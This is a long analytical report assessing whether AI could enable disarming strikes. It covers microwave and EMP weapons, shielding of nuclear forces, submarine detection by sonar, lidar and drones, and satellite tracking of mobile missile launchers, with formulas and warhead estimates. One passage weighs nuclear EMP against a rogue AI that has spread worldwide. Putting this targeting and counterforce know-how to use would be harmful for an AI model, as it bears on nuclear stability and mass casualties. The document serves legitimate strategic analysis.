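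Lockheed Martin has applied the same idea to drone defence. UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough* reports the company's claim that one of its flying microwave weapons can disable more than 50 drones in a single mission. Lailari and colleagues also expect new interest in "e-bombs", which convert the energy of a conventional explosion into an electromagnetic pulse. Engineers have discussed these for decades, but no armed force has fielded one.

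### What AI could improve

AI is better suited to designing microwave weapons than to many other kinds of weapons research. Engineers can simulate how a component behaves, build it and fire it thousands of times in a laboratory, without needing a missile range or a submarine. Much of the remaining work seems to be of this kind. Suprani and colleagues found that 28 per cent of recent Chinese patents in the field mentioned electrical breakdown or heat stress, and they think keeping the equipment intact is now a bigger problem than generating power. An AI that searched through materials and shapes might design a lighter, more reliable weapon that is cheaper to build.

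AI could also help tune and aim microwave weapons. The Hurricane weapons can already change frequency to suit the target and the weather. Software could recognise a drone's model from its radar and camera images, select the frequency most likely to disrupt its electronics, and then work out the quickest way to sweep the beam across the swarm. To train such software, a state would have to test captured or copied drones, because different circuits fail in different ways.

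AI might make the largest difference in delivering these weapons. A cruise missile or drone that could navigate without satellite signals, avoid radars and find its own targets could bring a modest microwave weapon within a few hundred metres of them. An attacker might use hundreds of these missiles or drones to shut down air-defence radars or electricity substations. But they would face the same defences as other missiles and drones. One that got so close could also often do more lasting damage with explosives.

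A microwave beam weakens with distance, whatever the weapon's design. Suprani and colleagues report a Chinese university's claim of up to 100 gigawatts of power, fifty times the figure for the Hurricane 3000. With the same antenna, fifty times the power would extend the range only sevenfold, from three kilometres to about 21. Published power figures may refer to the electrical pulse that feeds the weapon, and only part of that energy leaves the antenna.

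Air also limits how much power an antenna can transmit. At sea level, air breaks down and conducts at roughly three million volts per metre, and the glowing gas blocks the beam. Each square metre of antenna can therefore transmit at most about 12 gigawatts, or somewhat more if the pulses are extremely short. A 100-gigawatt weapon would need at least eight square metres of antenna, which is practical on a truck but awkward on a missile. At high altitude, the thinner air breaks down more easily.

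A microwave beam aimed at a satellite meets little air for most of the way, but it weakens with distance. Chinascope reports claims that a five-tonne Chinese device, the TPG1000C, can produce 20 gigawatts for up to a minute and could damage satellites in low orbit. If an antenna with a gain of 1,000 transmitted all of that power, the field would be about 45 volts per metre at 550 kilometres, the height of many Starlink satellites. At 36,000 kilometres, where the United States keeps many of its missile-warning satellites, it would be less than 1 volt per metre. A much larger dish could multiply these figures many times. Jamming a satellite's sensitive receiver takes far less energy than destroying its circuits, so a ground weapon could still interfere with communications.

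### Hardening nuclear forces

Shielding is the limit that matters most for nuclear deterrence. A continuous metal box keeps out most of a pulse, because the field drives currents in the metal that cancel it inside. Engineers measure the reduction in decibels (dB):

field inside = field outside ÷ 10^(dB ÷ 20).

Vermeer gives 20 decibels of shielding for a windowless building with metal siding, which reduces the nuclear standard of 50,000 volts per metre to 5,000. The US military's standard for important communications sites on the ground, MIL-STD-188-125-1, requires about 80 decibels over much of the frequency range, which reduces the same pulse to five volts per metre. Even a weapon that produced twice the nuclear standard would produce only ten volts per metre inside. EPRI sells tests based on the same military standard to civilian customers, so the methods are not secret.

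Every opening weakens the shield, so doors need metal seals, air vents need metal grids and each incoming cable needs a filter or surge arrester. Fibre-optic cables avoid the problem because glass does not conduct electricity. Staff also have to inspect the site for years, because a corroded seal or a carelessly drilled hole can let the pulse in.

Antennas are harder to protect because they have to let radio signals through. Lailari and colleagues point out that radars, antennas and external wiring leave even deep bunkers partly exposed, and they cite Chinese scientists who doubt that any facility can be fully hardened. Planners compensate with spare antennas, protective circuits and several ways of sending the same order. A pulse might therefore interrupt the flow of orders for minutes or hours even if the underground computers kept working.

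The missiles are well protected. A closed silo surrounds its missile with steel and concrete, and the crews have a power supply independent of the civilian grid. Seawater conducts electricity so well that a one-megahertz pulse loses almost two-thirds of its strength every 25 centimetres, so a submarine on patrol would be exposed only through an antenna near the surface. Bombers are easier to reach, but their metal skins give some protection, and during the Cold War the US Air Force exposed whole aircraft to simulated pulses on a giant wooden platform in New Mexico. Much less is public about Russian and Chinese mobile launchers. Lailari and colleagues think that many of China's older military systems have no hardening, although they are writing mainly about a conventional war over Taiwan.

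Uncertainty about hardening favours the defender. Vermeer thinks only a real burst could show what a pulse would do to modern electronics, so a general who expected a pulse to disable 90 per cent of a rival's launchers could not test that estimate beforehand.

A state with EMP weapons might shut down its rival's power stations, air defences and factories, but the rival could still retaliate from its silos and submarines. This helps to explain why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put "exotic EMP devices" among the weapons of subnuclear dominance. EMP would belong in the higher tier, with weapons that could overcome nuclear deterrence, only if it could reliably stop every launch order or enable some other weapon to destroy the missiles.

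High-altitude EMP does not fit the word "subnuclear" well, because it comes from a nuclear explosion. The victim would detect a nuclear missile and then the explosion, and might retaliate with nuclear weapons. High-altitude EMP also requires no advanced AI, and Russia and China can already produce it, so it gives the United States no advantage over them. Only non-nuclear EMP could therefore be a superweapon in the sense used here.

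### Pulses against drones and AI

Microwave weapons become more valuable as drones become more autonomous, because they can damage a drone's circuits even if it has no radio link to jam. Lailari and colleagues note that this includes drones guided by fibre-optic cable, since their motors and cameras still contain metal. Kunertova expects shielding to be a problem for cheap drones because it adds cost and weight and shortens flights. A thin metal skin need not weigh much, but it would need openings for the drone's cameras, antennas and motor wires. Some makers will probably shield the most important circuits and accept the loss of the rest.

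Kunertova also examined whether a government might use a nuclear pulse against military AI. NATO's chief scientist and the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, held a workshop where specialists considered how to respond to a mass attack by AI-guided drones in the Baltic region. The participants preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyberattacks, lasers and microwaves. They judged a nuclear pulse the least likely and most escalatory response, and agreed that NATO could not accept one over its own territory.

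A workshop of Western specialists is weak evidence of what Russia would do. Kunertova describes a less likely future in which states come to treat nuclear EMP as a normal weapon against AI-enabled forces. According to a 2017 report to the EMP Commission that she cites, many experts in Russia and elsewhere do not think a nuclear pulse has to follow the same rules as other nuclear attacks. A leader who believed that might use one, hoping the other side would see it as electronic warfare.

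Vermeer considers a more extreme use, against a rogue AI that has spread around the world and threatens humanity. If the AI depended on equipment spread over a tenth of the Earth's land, about 150 bursts might cover that area, using fewer than a tenth of the warheads the United States has deployed. But data centres often have walls that would weaken the pulse, and the AI might recover from stored copies. Loss of electricity could disrupt it more than direct damage to its chips, but the blackout would also deprive people of the power, computers and communications they needed to fight back. Vermeer concludes that the option would make sense only against a threat to human survival, and even then only if the other nuclear powers had agreed to it or clearly understood its purpose. Otherwise, they would see American nuclear missiles rising and have good reason to think a first strike had begun.

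## Finding missile submarines at sea

Seawater protects submarines on patrol from electromagnetic pulses and hides them from most sensors. To destroy them, an attacker would have to detect each boat, tell it apart from other vessels and track it until a weapon arrived.

### Why one sighting is not enough

A submarine keeps moving after a sensor detects it. If its speed is *v*, then after a time *t* it could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π × (*v* × *t*)². If one weapon destroys any submarine within a distance *r*, the attacker needs roughly

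weapons = (*v* × *t* ÷ *r*)².

Pimpale gives a lethal radius of 2.25 miles (3.6 kilometres) for a one-megaton nuclear depth charge. This is plausible because standard formulas for underwater explosions give a pressure near 100 atmospheres at that distance. That is about the pressure a kilometre below the surface, and missile submarines probably cannot dive nearly that deep. The table applies his figure to a submarine moving at five knots (9.3 kilometres an hour).

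| Time since contact | Area the boat could be in | One-megaton weapons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 67 square kilometres | 2 |
| 1 hour | 270 square kilometres | 7 |
| 6 hours | 9,700 square kilometres | about 240 |
| 24 hours | 155,000 square kilometres | about 3,800 |

After a day, destroying one boat would take more warheads than the US stockpile of 3,700. These figures are too low, because the circles of destruction have to overlap to leave no gaps. A 100-kiloton warhead, close in yield to the most common American submarine warhead, would reach less than half as far, so the attacker would need more than four times as many.

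A single one-megaton weapon would be enough against a missile submarine if it exploded within 23 minutes of an exact sighting. An attacker therefore needs to track every boat continuously or sight each one just before the strike. The traditional method is to trail each missile submarine with an attack submarine, a boat built to hunt ships and other submarines with torpedoes.

### Passive sonar

Passive sonar is an array of underwater microphones that picks up noise from a submarine's machinery and propeller. It gives off no sound, so a crew can use it to follow another submarine unnoticed. A single array shows only the direction of a noise, so the crew has to manoeuvre to work out the distance.

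The range at which sonar can detect a submarine depends heavily on the submarine's speed. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) reports estimates of this range by Chinese naval researchers for two American sonars in the Miyako Strait, a passage 250 kilometres wide from the East China Sea to the open Pacific.

| Sonar | Range against a slow submarine | Range against a fast submarine |
|---|---|---|
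| Array towed by a ship | 1–6 km | 3–49 km |
| Long array on the seabed | 5–63 km | 50–90 km |

These figures come from calculations. Navies keep their measured ranges secret, so the public debate has to rely on models, physics and Cold War history.

Engineers express improvements in sonar in decibels. If sound spreads evenly in all directions,

new range = old range × 10^(gain in dB ÷ 20).

A sonar gain of 6 decibels doubles the detection range, but making the submarine 6 decibels quieter cancels that increase. In shallow water, where the surface and seabed confine the sound, the same gain could at best quadruple the range.

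Ocean conditions can affect detection range more than the equipment does. In the deep South China Sea, background noise can vary by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, which by the formula changes the range tenfold. Off Hainan, a Chinese island with a missile-submarine base, a small change in direction can change the sound loss by 20 to 30 decibels. Stefanick concludes that such variations can reduce detection ranges more than decades of submarine quieting. Modern submarines are also very quiet. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither crew had detected the other.

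### How the United States tracked Soviet submarines

In the late 1960s and 1970s, Soviet submarines had to sail close to the United States because their missiles had a short range. Many passed through the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, where the US Navy had laid seabed microphones as part of a network called SOSUS. These used the deep sound channel, a layer of the ocean that traps sound and carries it for hundreds of miles. SOSUS gave a submarine's rough position, which aircraft and attack submarines then narrowed down. The noise of their own propulsion often kept Soviet crews from hearing the American submarine behind them.

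By the 1980s, Soviet submarines carried missiles with enough range to reach the United States from waters near the Soviet coast. The Soviet navy kept the submarines there in defended areas called "bastions", which were too shallow for the deep sound channel. The United States responded by towing microphone arrays behind ships and tapping Soviet undersea communication cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, a former commander of the Pacific Fleet, recalled that "we could do a body count and know exactly where they were". The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press write in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) that the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea.

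This history shows that missile submarines are not naturally invulnerable, but the American advantage depended on Soviet boats being much louder than American ones, and that gap has since narrowed. In 2021 an American general told Congress that Russia's newest cruise-missile submarines were nearly as quiet as American ones. The US Navy also has fewer attack submarines to hunt with than it did in the Cold War, down from 96 in 1985 to 50 in 2022. A retired naval intelligence officer testified in 2018 that the Navy could not be highly certain of finding Chinese missile submarines once a crisis had begun. Stefanick thinks the United States is very unlikely to regain its Cold War advantage over either country.

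### Active sonar

Active sonar sends out a pulse of sound and picks up the echo, so it can detect a submarine that makes no noise. Pimpale puts the range of low-frequency systems at around 50 to 100 kilometres, although the exact figures are secret. Stefanick cites ranges of 3.5 to 5 kilometres for a higher-frequency sonar in the Yellow Sea, depending on the season and the depth of the equipment.

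A sonar pulse has to travel to the submarine and back before the hunter can detect it, so the crew can usually hear the pulse well before the echo is strong enough to reveal their boat, and can then turn away. Coatings on the hull absorb some of the sound. A submarine could also transmit sound waves that partly cancel the echo.

Active sonar suits a defender better than an intruder, who has to stay hidden. A navy can put sound sources and silent receivers in different places on the seabed in its own waters. An enemy submarine's crew would hear the sources but would not know where the receivers were.

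### Radar and lasers

A moving submarine leaves turbulence behind it and disturbs the layers of different temperature and saltiness it passes through. Some of this disturbance can reach the surface and change the pattern of small waves. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which builds detailed images from a moving aircraft or satellite, can sometimes detect the change through cloud and at night.

American and Soviet scientists worked on detecting submarine wakes by radar from the 1970s. A Chinese simulation that Stefanick quotes found that a wake could show up in radar images "under appropriate circumstances". The chance fell sharply if the boat was slow or deep, or if the wind was strong. Missile submarines on patrol are normally slow and deep. Stefanick knows of no evidence that radar satellites can reliably track them in the open ocean, but he thinks radar on aircraft might help a defender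 find attack submarines moving quickly through shallow water.

In laser sounding, or lidar, an aircraft or satellite fires pulses of light into the water and measures the light that reflects back. The method does not depend on the submarine's speed. Pimpale writes that lidar can find submarines within 200 metres of the surface, and that China is working on a system to reach 500 metres. Cloud blocks the light, and it covers between 50 and nearly 80 per cent of the Taiwan Strait, depending on the season. An aircraft could fly below the cloud, but over a rival's bastion it would be within reach of air defences.

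A satellite searching with a laser would also need a lot of power. It travels about seven kilometres a second, so Stefanick calculates that it would need roughly 2,000 pulses a second to hit a ten-metre-wide object three times. At one joule a pulse, that takes two kilowatts of laser light. By the same arithmetic, 100 parallel lines spaced 100 metres apart would take 200 kilowatts and cover a strip only ten kilometres wide. Each satellite would also produce false alarms from whales and anything else of about the right size, and a defender could interfere with it by shining a fairly weak light upwards.

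Pimpale thinks an attacker who can choose the day of the attack could manage these problems with large constellations of radar and lidar satellites, made affordable by AI, and underwater drones to follow whatever the satellites find. But the attacker would need clear skies over every submarine that radar had missed, and neither radar nor lidar can detect submarines under sea ice, where Russian and sometimes American ones operate.

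### Magnetic fields and other faint traces

A steel submarine slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field. Aircraft already carry magnetometers to confirm a boat's position, but Stefanick puts their range at about 1,000 metres. The signal weakens with the cube of distance, so

gain in range = (gain in sensitivity)^(1/3).

Coy's 2025 Massachusetts Institute of Technology thesis, *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, examines the quantum sensors that feature in many predictions of a "transparent ocean". Because a submarine's magnetic signal weakens with the cube of distance, a sensor ten times as sensitive would have slightly more than twice the range. Extending the range from one kilometre to 100 would take a million-fold improvement. Even with a more sensitive sensor, the operator must still separate the submarine's signal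 from natural changes in the magnetic field.

Some specialists claim a range of six kilometres for quantum magnetometers, and Pimpale attributes one such detector to China. If it worked at that range at sea, an aircraft carrying it at 400 kilometres an hour could search up to 4,800 square kilometres an hour. About 90 aircraft in the air around the clock could search ten million square kilometres in a day. But the flights would be obvious, and decoys with a magnetic field similar to a submarine's could mislead the aircraft.

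Other traces are weaker still. Electric fields from the hull fade into the background within tens of metres, and gravity sensors appear to offer no advantage over magnetic ones. Pimpale is more hopeful about neutrinos, particles from the submarine's reactor that pass through any shielding. He estimates that the reactor may release 10^18 neutrinos a second. At ten kilometres, about 80,000 a second would cross each square centimetre, compared with roughly 65 billion from the Sun. Differences in energy would help distinguish reactor neutrinos from solar ones, but a practical detector would need a major advance in physics, and Pimpale calls the idea speculative.

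### Underwater drones

Drones could avoid having to search the ocean for submarines by waiting outside a port and following each one as it left. AI could eventually coordinate swarms of uncrewed vessels that find and follow missile submarines, according to the Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent*. Autonomy is an obstacle today because a drone must handle currents, reefs, fishing nets and a target that may change course at any time, all on its own. Pimpale expects AI to solve much of this.

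AI would do less to improve a drone's endurance. Chinese researchers calculated that a large American drone, refitted with a better power source, could travel for 29 hours at 19 kilometres an hour, covering 560 kilometres, or for about 12 days at 9.3 kilometres an hour, covering 2,780 kilometres. A missile submarine can stay submerged for months. Diesel engines could power a drone for longer, but they are noisy. Pimpale suggests small nuclear reactors. Stefanick replies that a reactor quiet enough for the job would make the drone nearly as expensive as an attack submarine.

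A series of drones could instead take turns. Because nobody would know the submarine's route in advance, replacements would have to be waiting wherever it might go:

drones needed = patrol area ÷ (distance between drones)².

Stefanick assumes a patrol area of ten million square kilometres and drones that can signal to one another over ten kilometres. The search would then need about 100,000 drones on station, and many more in transit or under repair. At an assumed $5 million each, those on station would cost $500 billion. Pimpale thinks AI could cut costs to a tenth, which would bring the total down to $50 billion, within reach of a superpower. But ten kilometres is optimistic for underwater communication, and a transmitter loud enough to reach that far could alert the submarine.

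The target's navy can also check whether its missile submarines are being followed. A submarine can pass over friendly seabed sensors, which have a good chance of detecting anything behind it. Cold War analysts called this "delousing". It works against both drones and crewed submarines, and it takes little effort near port, where the navy knows when and where its own submarine will pass. Patrols there also make it hard to attach a tracking beacon to a submarine before it sails.

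### What AI can improve

AI can help most by separating signals from noise. In Breaking Defense's *Transparent Sea* (2024), Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that navies have enough good sensors but collect too much data, and too messy, for people to sort. A neural network might recognise a faint pattern in hours of recordings. It might also combine evidence from different sensors, which is known as data fusion, and notice that several weak contacts fit the path of one submarine.

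The difficulty of finding missile submarines at sea depends on the rate of false alarms. Suppose a network makes a million decisions an hour about whether a sound comes from a submarine, and wrongly reports one once in every 10,000 decisions. It would report 2,400 false submarines a day, compared with perhaps ten real ones. An AI that made a hundredth as many mistakes would reduce this to 24 a day, which aircraft might be able to check. A conventional system could also reduce false alarms by ignoring weaker sounds, but it would then miss more real submarines.

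Tracking software joins successive contacts into a path. If there are too many false contacts, it joins those too. Stefanick cites research showing that tracking can fail beyond a certain density of false contacts, even with unlimited computing power. Faster chips and better software cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect.

AI also needs recordings of the submarines it is meant to find. Chinese articles have suggested that an AI-based system could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5 per cent. Kaushal and his colleague Edward Black think this would require many layers of linked sensors and, presumably, a great deal of data on each target's characteristic noise, Asia Times reports. A defender has an advantage in collecting such data because fixed sensors in its home waters can record the same stretch of sea for years. It could also use AI to generate convincing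 decoy sounds, although playing back a recording of a real submarine may work almost as well.

The most recent broad assessment, Sanchez's *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (2026), examined quantum sensors, space-based sensors, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve detection, and only incrementally. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. The engineer David Stupples, however, forecasts that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s, according to Asia Times.

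If AI made undersea research ten times faster, as in OpenAI's illustration, Sanchez's timeline could shrink from decades to years. Faster research might well reveal an effect that nobody has thought to measure, but magnetic fields would still weaken with the cube of distance.

### Open ocean and defended bastions

American missile submarines patrol alone in tens of millions of square kilometres of the Atlantic and Pacific, an area so large that it protects them by making them hard to find. The US Navy escorts them out of port, where an enemy submarine or drone would have its best chance of starting to follow them, but they largely travel without escorts after that. Stefanick calls them "essentially invulnerable" at sea and expects them to remain so for at least 20 years.

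Russian and Chinese submarines stay closer to home because American boats and allied sensors could detect them on the way to the open ocean. Stefanick estimates that each country's bastions cover about three million square kilometres. He imagines ten American attack submarines looking for five missile submarines in one country's waters, with each hunter moving at ten kilometres an hour and detecting everything within ten kilometres on either side. He also assumes that the Americans know which fifth of the area holds each boat. Then

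time for one complete search = area ÷ (width searched × speed × number of hunters).

The search would take about 63 days if the submarines stayed still. If they move, they can enter areas the hunters have already searched, and a 95 per cent chance of finding any given submarine takes about 180 days. Using AI to double the sonar range would cut this to about 90 days. The American patrol area is at least ten times larger, so a similar search there would take around five years.

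In this example, nobody attacks the hunters. In a real bastion, the defenders would use seabed sensors, aircraft, mines and other submarines against them. Russia, for instance, has developed a seabed sonar network called Harmony for its northern waters. If the defenders are three times as likely to find a hunter in any given hour as the hunter is to find its target, the hunter has a 75 per cent chance of being found first. Decoys would improve the defenders' odds by wasting the hunter's time. Russia's Surrogat, an underwater drone with an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, can imitate a submarine and lay a false trail, although Stefanick could not confirm that it was in service.

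Searching both countries' bastions at this rate would occupy 20 of America's 50 attack submarines. In a war over Taiwan, the Navy would also want them to sink Chinese ships and protect its aircraft carriers.

China has the smallest of the three forces and the most to gain from staying near its coast. *Testimony of RADM Mike Brookes* (Brookes, 2026) gives the US naval intelligence view that China's six missile submarines can now reach parts of the United States from inside the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Before the JL-3 missile, they would have had to pass through straits where American and Japanese sensors could detect them. Chinese military academics still worry about American surveillance of boats leaving port. Brookes expects a quieter class, the Type 096, to enter service in the late 2020s or 2030s with missiles that can reach much more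 of the United States.

China is building its own version of SOSUS. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a five-layer network across the western Pacific that extends from the seabed to space. Brookes describes sonar arrays, drones and satellite-linked buoys that monitor important waterways such as the South China Sea. Such a network would make it more dangerous for American attack submarines to hunt in Chinese waters. It threatens American missile submarines much less, because they can patrol thousands of kilometres away.

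### Whether technology favours the hunter

Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and faster data processing are making nuclear weapons harder to hide than ever. They cite the trailing of Soviet submarines as proof that no nuclear force is inherently secure. Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object, in a published exchange with them titled *New Era or New Error?* (2019), that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid basis for applying this conclusion to American missile submarines.

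Stefanick thinks the same technologies will help submarines more than the forces hunting them. A defender can connect sensors to shore by cable, recharge drones nearby and protect both with aircraft. An attacker has to operate the same equipment secretly, far from home and over a larger area. He also expects the United States, China and Russia to improve their sensors at similar rates, so that none gains a long lead.

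The two sides partly agree. Lieber and Press accept that the most powerful countries should still be able to protect their nuclear forces, but expect weaker ones to struggle. Stefanick agrees that American submarines are the safest and that whether Chinese submarines survive depends partly on how many attack submarines the United States sends after them.

Pimpale challenges the assumption of similar progress. He concedes that Stefanick may be right about the technology, but argues that a country far ahead in AI could field new sensors in two to four years, while its rival would need at least five to seven years to build better submarines. During that gap, the rival's submarines could be exposed. His comparison leaves out faster remedies, such as adding decoys, jamming radar satellites or changing patrol routes, which a navy would probably start as soon as it noticed thousands of unfamiliar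 sensors. Pimpale answers that the attacker might hide the sensors, for instance by secretly adding radar to a communications network such as Starlink.

For American submarines, the public evidence clearly supports Stefanick. Threatening them would take an unknown physical effect or an enormous sensor network, which would be hard to conceal. Russian and Chinese boats have less room to hide and a history of being followed, so a large American lead in AI could matter more against them. Tracking is also one of the few parts of a disarming strike that a state can practise in peacetime. An American commander could predict where each boat was and check some of the predictions against satellite pictures when the boats returned to port, and the rival might never learn how accurate the predictions had been.

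## Finding mobile launchers and destroying silos

A mobile launcher is a truck about 20 metres long. Unlike a submerged submarine, it is visible to satellites hundreds of kilometres away. But an attacker has to distinguish it from ordinary traffic and know where it will be when a warhead arrives, perhaps half an hour after launch. Silos are easy to find on satellite images, but only a very close hit will destroy one.

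### Where launchers go in a crisis

According to Pimpale, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime and send them out when tension rises. In garrison they are easy targets, because ordinary shelters are far weaker than silos. Arms Control Wonk's *KTSSMing Them Softly* estimates that one 10-kiloton North Korean warhead that typically misses by 80 metres would have a more than 99 per cent chance of destroying a cluster of three South Korean missile shelters. An attacker who caught the launchers in garrison by complete surprise might not have to track them.

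An attacker must track the launchers once they disperse, and a state that feared its submarines were vulnerable might keep some launchers dispersed all the time. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, also worry about the hours before dispersal. If satellites showed crews preparing to leave, a rival that expected war might attack before they left.

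A small country may be able to keep even its garrisons secret. CSIS describes a base near North Korea's border with China that probably holds six to nine launchers for intercontinental missiles. It is one of roughly 15 to 20 missile sites that North Korea has never declared. Most such bases lie in narrow mountain valleys, and CSIS reports that they almost always have underground shelters for the launchers.

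### Cameras and radar in orbit

Satellite cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, conditions that Fetter and Sankaran estimate are met about 30 per cent of the time over land. Using weather records for 2021, they found that cameras could have observed two American submarine bases and two bomber bases simultaneously for only 64 hours that year. An attacker could wait for one of those hours when planning a surprise strike, but probably not in the middle of a crisis.

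Radar has neither limit. Synthetic aperture radar is best at finding parked vehicles. Ground moving target indication detects the small change in frequency of echoes from moving objects. It can search large areas quickly, but it cannot detect a launcher that has stopped. It is also difficult to use from orbit, because the satellite itself travels at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour has only 0.15 per cent of that speed.

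Radar operators have to give up detail to cover more area. A launcher is about 80 pixels long at a resolution of 25 centimetres, but only two pixels long at ten metres, which is more practical for a wide search. Radar satellites also image the ground from the side, so mountains cast radar shadows over the valleys behind them. Pimpale notes that many Russian and Chinese patrol routes run through mountains for this reason. Using several satellites at different angles would reduce the shadows, and cameras can photograph a valley from directly overhead on a clear day.

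Two studies estimate how many radar satellites finding mobile launchers would take. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on costs, compared several designs in 2007. *Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, simulated constellations and the attacks they would support.

| Constellation | Satellites | What it could do | Cost |
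|---|---|---|---|
| CBO's most capable option | 21 | Image a given area 20–40% of the time, or detect fairly fast vehicles there 40–67% of the time | $66–95 billion over 20 years |
| Larger version, one-metre detail | 88 | Image a given area 75% of the time | About $1 billion for each added satellite |
| Larger version, ten-centimetre detail | 300 | Image a given area 75% of the time | About $1 billion for each added satellite |
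| MacDonald | 50 or more | Track launchers, if the defender takes no countermeasures | A few hundred billion dollars |

Even at 75 per cent coverage, a launcher would be out of view for a quarter of the time.

Radar satellites have since become much smaller. The Finnish company ICEYE builds 85-kilogram ones for $5 million to $10 million each, with detail as fine as 25 centimetres. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that a small radar satellite covers only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit as one of the CBO's $1 billion satellites. Matching that coverage would take about 100 small satellites, which would cost $500 million to $1 billion before launch. Small satellites therefore do not make it much cheaper to search a given area, but a hundred of them can pass over the same road far more often than one large satellite can.

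### Why the time between passes matters

When a warhead lands, the attacker's information about a launcher is out of date by

age of sighting = time since the last pass + time to decide + missile flight time.

The table assumes that a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and that a warhead of about 100 kilotons destroys any launcher within three kilometres. The last column uses the same formula as for submarines, as if the launcher could drive at full speed in any direction.

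| Age of sighting at impact | Stretch of road the launcher could be on | Warheads needed on a single road | Warheads needed in open country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 13 km | 3 | 5 |
| 30 minutes | 40 km | 7 | 44 |
| 1 hour | 80 km | 14 | 178 |
| 3 hours | 240 km | 40 | 1,600 |

Real launchers fall between the last two columns, because they have a choice of roads but cannot cross every forest and river. Fetter and Sankaran reach similar figures for the time a missile is in flight. They estimate up to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen if it can choose between roads or leave them.

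Long gaps between satellite passes also let crews move between shelters unseen. Pimpale says that radar satellites now pass over a given region about every 30 minutes. A crew that allowed five minutes at each end of that gap to get under cover could drive for 20 minutes, or 13 kilometres, between shelters. If the gap fell to ten minutes, the crew would have no time to drive. An attacker could also force crews to take cover more often by launching dummy satellites.

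Even with continuous satellite coverage, a launcher could move while the missile is in flight, which takes 20 to 40 minutes for most long-range missiles. Pimpale suggests firing from submarines close to the coast, on low trajectories that cover 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes, but some launchers operate too far inland for this to work. The attacker could instead send each missile the launcher's updated position during the flight, but American nuclear missiles cannot receive such updates. Fetter and Sankaran explain that the United States has avoided this feature because an enemy might block the signal or even divert the warhead. Ballistic warheads also cannot steer after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight. Taking full advantage of satellite tracking would therefore require new missiles as well as new satellites.

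### American tracking satellites in 2026

The United States is moving this kind of surveillance from aircraft to orbit. In 2025, the US Space Force planned to launch its first satellites for tracking vehicles on the ground within a year (Albon, 2025, *Space Force preps infrastructure, operators for target-tracking mission*). Pimpale (2026) gives 2028 for the first launches. In July 2026, the nominee to lead the Space Force called such satellites a top priority, along with the ability to disrupt Chinese military satellites (Wolfe, 2026, *Space Force Chief Nominee Schiess Counts Moving Target Indication Among Top Priorities*). By September, the service had set up its first operational unit for the task, ahead of new launches (Aviation Week, 2026, *USSF Preps First Space Surveillance Squadron Before New MTI Launches*).

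The number of satellites and the detail they will provide are secret. Their stated purpose is to help commanders follow tanks and supply trucks in a conventional war. But Russia and China could not easily tell a constellation built for that from one built to hunt nuclear launchers, since the same radar can do both. China is also launching many surveillance satellites, but these are less of a threat to nuclear forces because the United States has no mobile launchers to find.

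### The North Korean estimate and its critics

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, Keir Lieber and Daryl Press (2017) used maps to estimate how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover, and concluded that mobile launchers there were vulnerable. Their summary for the Belfer Center contrasts this with the 1991 Gulf War, when the coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and it can get their data to commanders much faster.

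The result does not easily apply to larger countries. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, praises the mapping but thinks readers could overestimate how exposed launchers are. He cites a footnote where Lieber and Press concede that they cannot apply the results directly to Russia or China. China is about 80 times the size of North Korea, and Russia about 140 times. Drones flying just outside a country's borders can also observe areas deep inside North Korea, but not deep inside Siberia.

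Other critics question the sensors. The Stanton Foundation's *Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that analysts have overestimated space radar by combining the wide search of one mode with the fine detail of another, though no existing satellite offers both at once. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korea's weapons, questioned in Inside Science's *Playing Nuclear Chess with North Korea* (2017) whether anyone could combine so much data reliably and deliver it in time to act on it.

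### What image recognition changes

Advances in AI since 2017 have resolved part of Lewis's question. Software can examine every radar image as it arrives, which no team of human analysts could do for a country the size of China. The remaining problem is distinguishing a small number of launchers from a much larger number of trucks.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers on its roads among a million other vehicles. A detector recognises 99 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the other vehicles. It finds 99 launchers and raises 1,000 false alarms, so

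chance that an alert is real = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) = 9 per cent.

An attacker who trusted the detector would aim at 1,099 vehicles to destroy 99 launchers. The detector would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 10,000 vehicles for half of its alerts to be real, and to about one in 90,000 for 90 per cent to be real.

A second, different sensor with the same error rates would reduce the 1,000 false alarms to about one and keep 98 of the launchers, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. In practice the mistakes overlap. A crane carrier that looks like a launcher on radar may also look like one on camera, and a defender can build decoys that look like launchers on both.

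Continuous tracking offers a better way around the problem. If satellites followed every large vehicle that left a known missile garrison, the software would have a few hundred suspects to check instead of a million. AI could help the search most by keeping track of each vehicle through traffic and from one satellite's view to the next. But the track has to be unbroken. If a launcher drives into a long tunnel with other trucks, the software has to identify it again when they come out.

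Missed launchers matter more to the attacker than false alarms do. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of finding each of 100 launchers has only a 37 per cent chance of finding them all (0.99^100). Each missed launcher could fire a missile with several warheads.

### Decoys, tunnels and disguises

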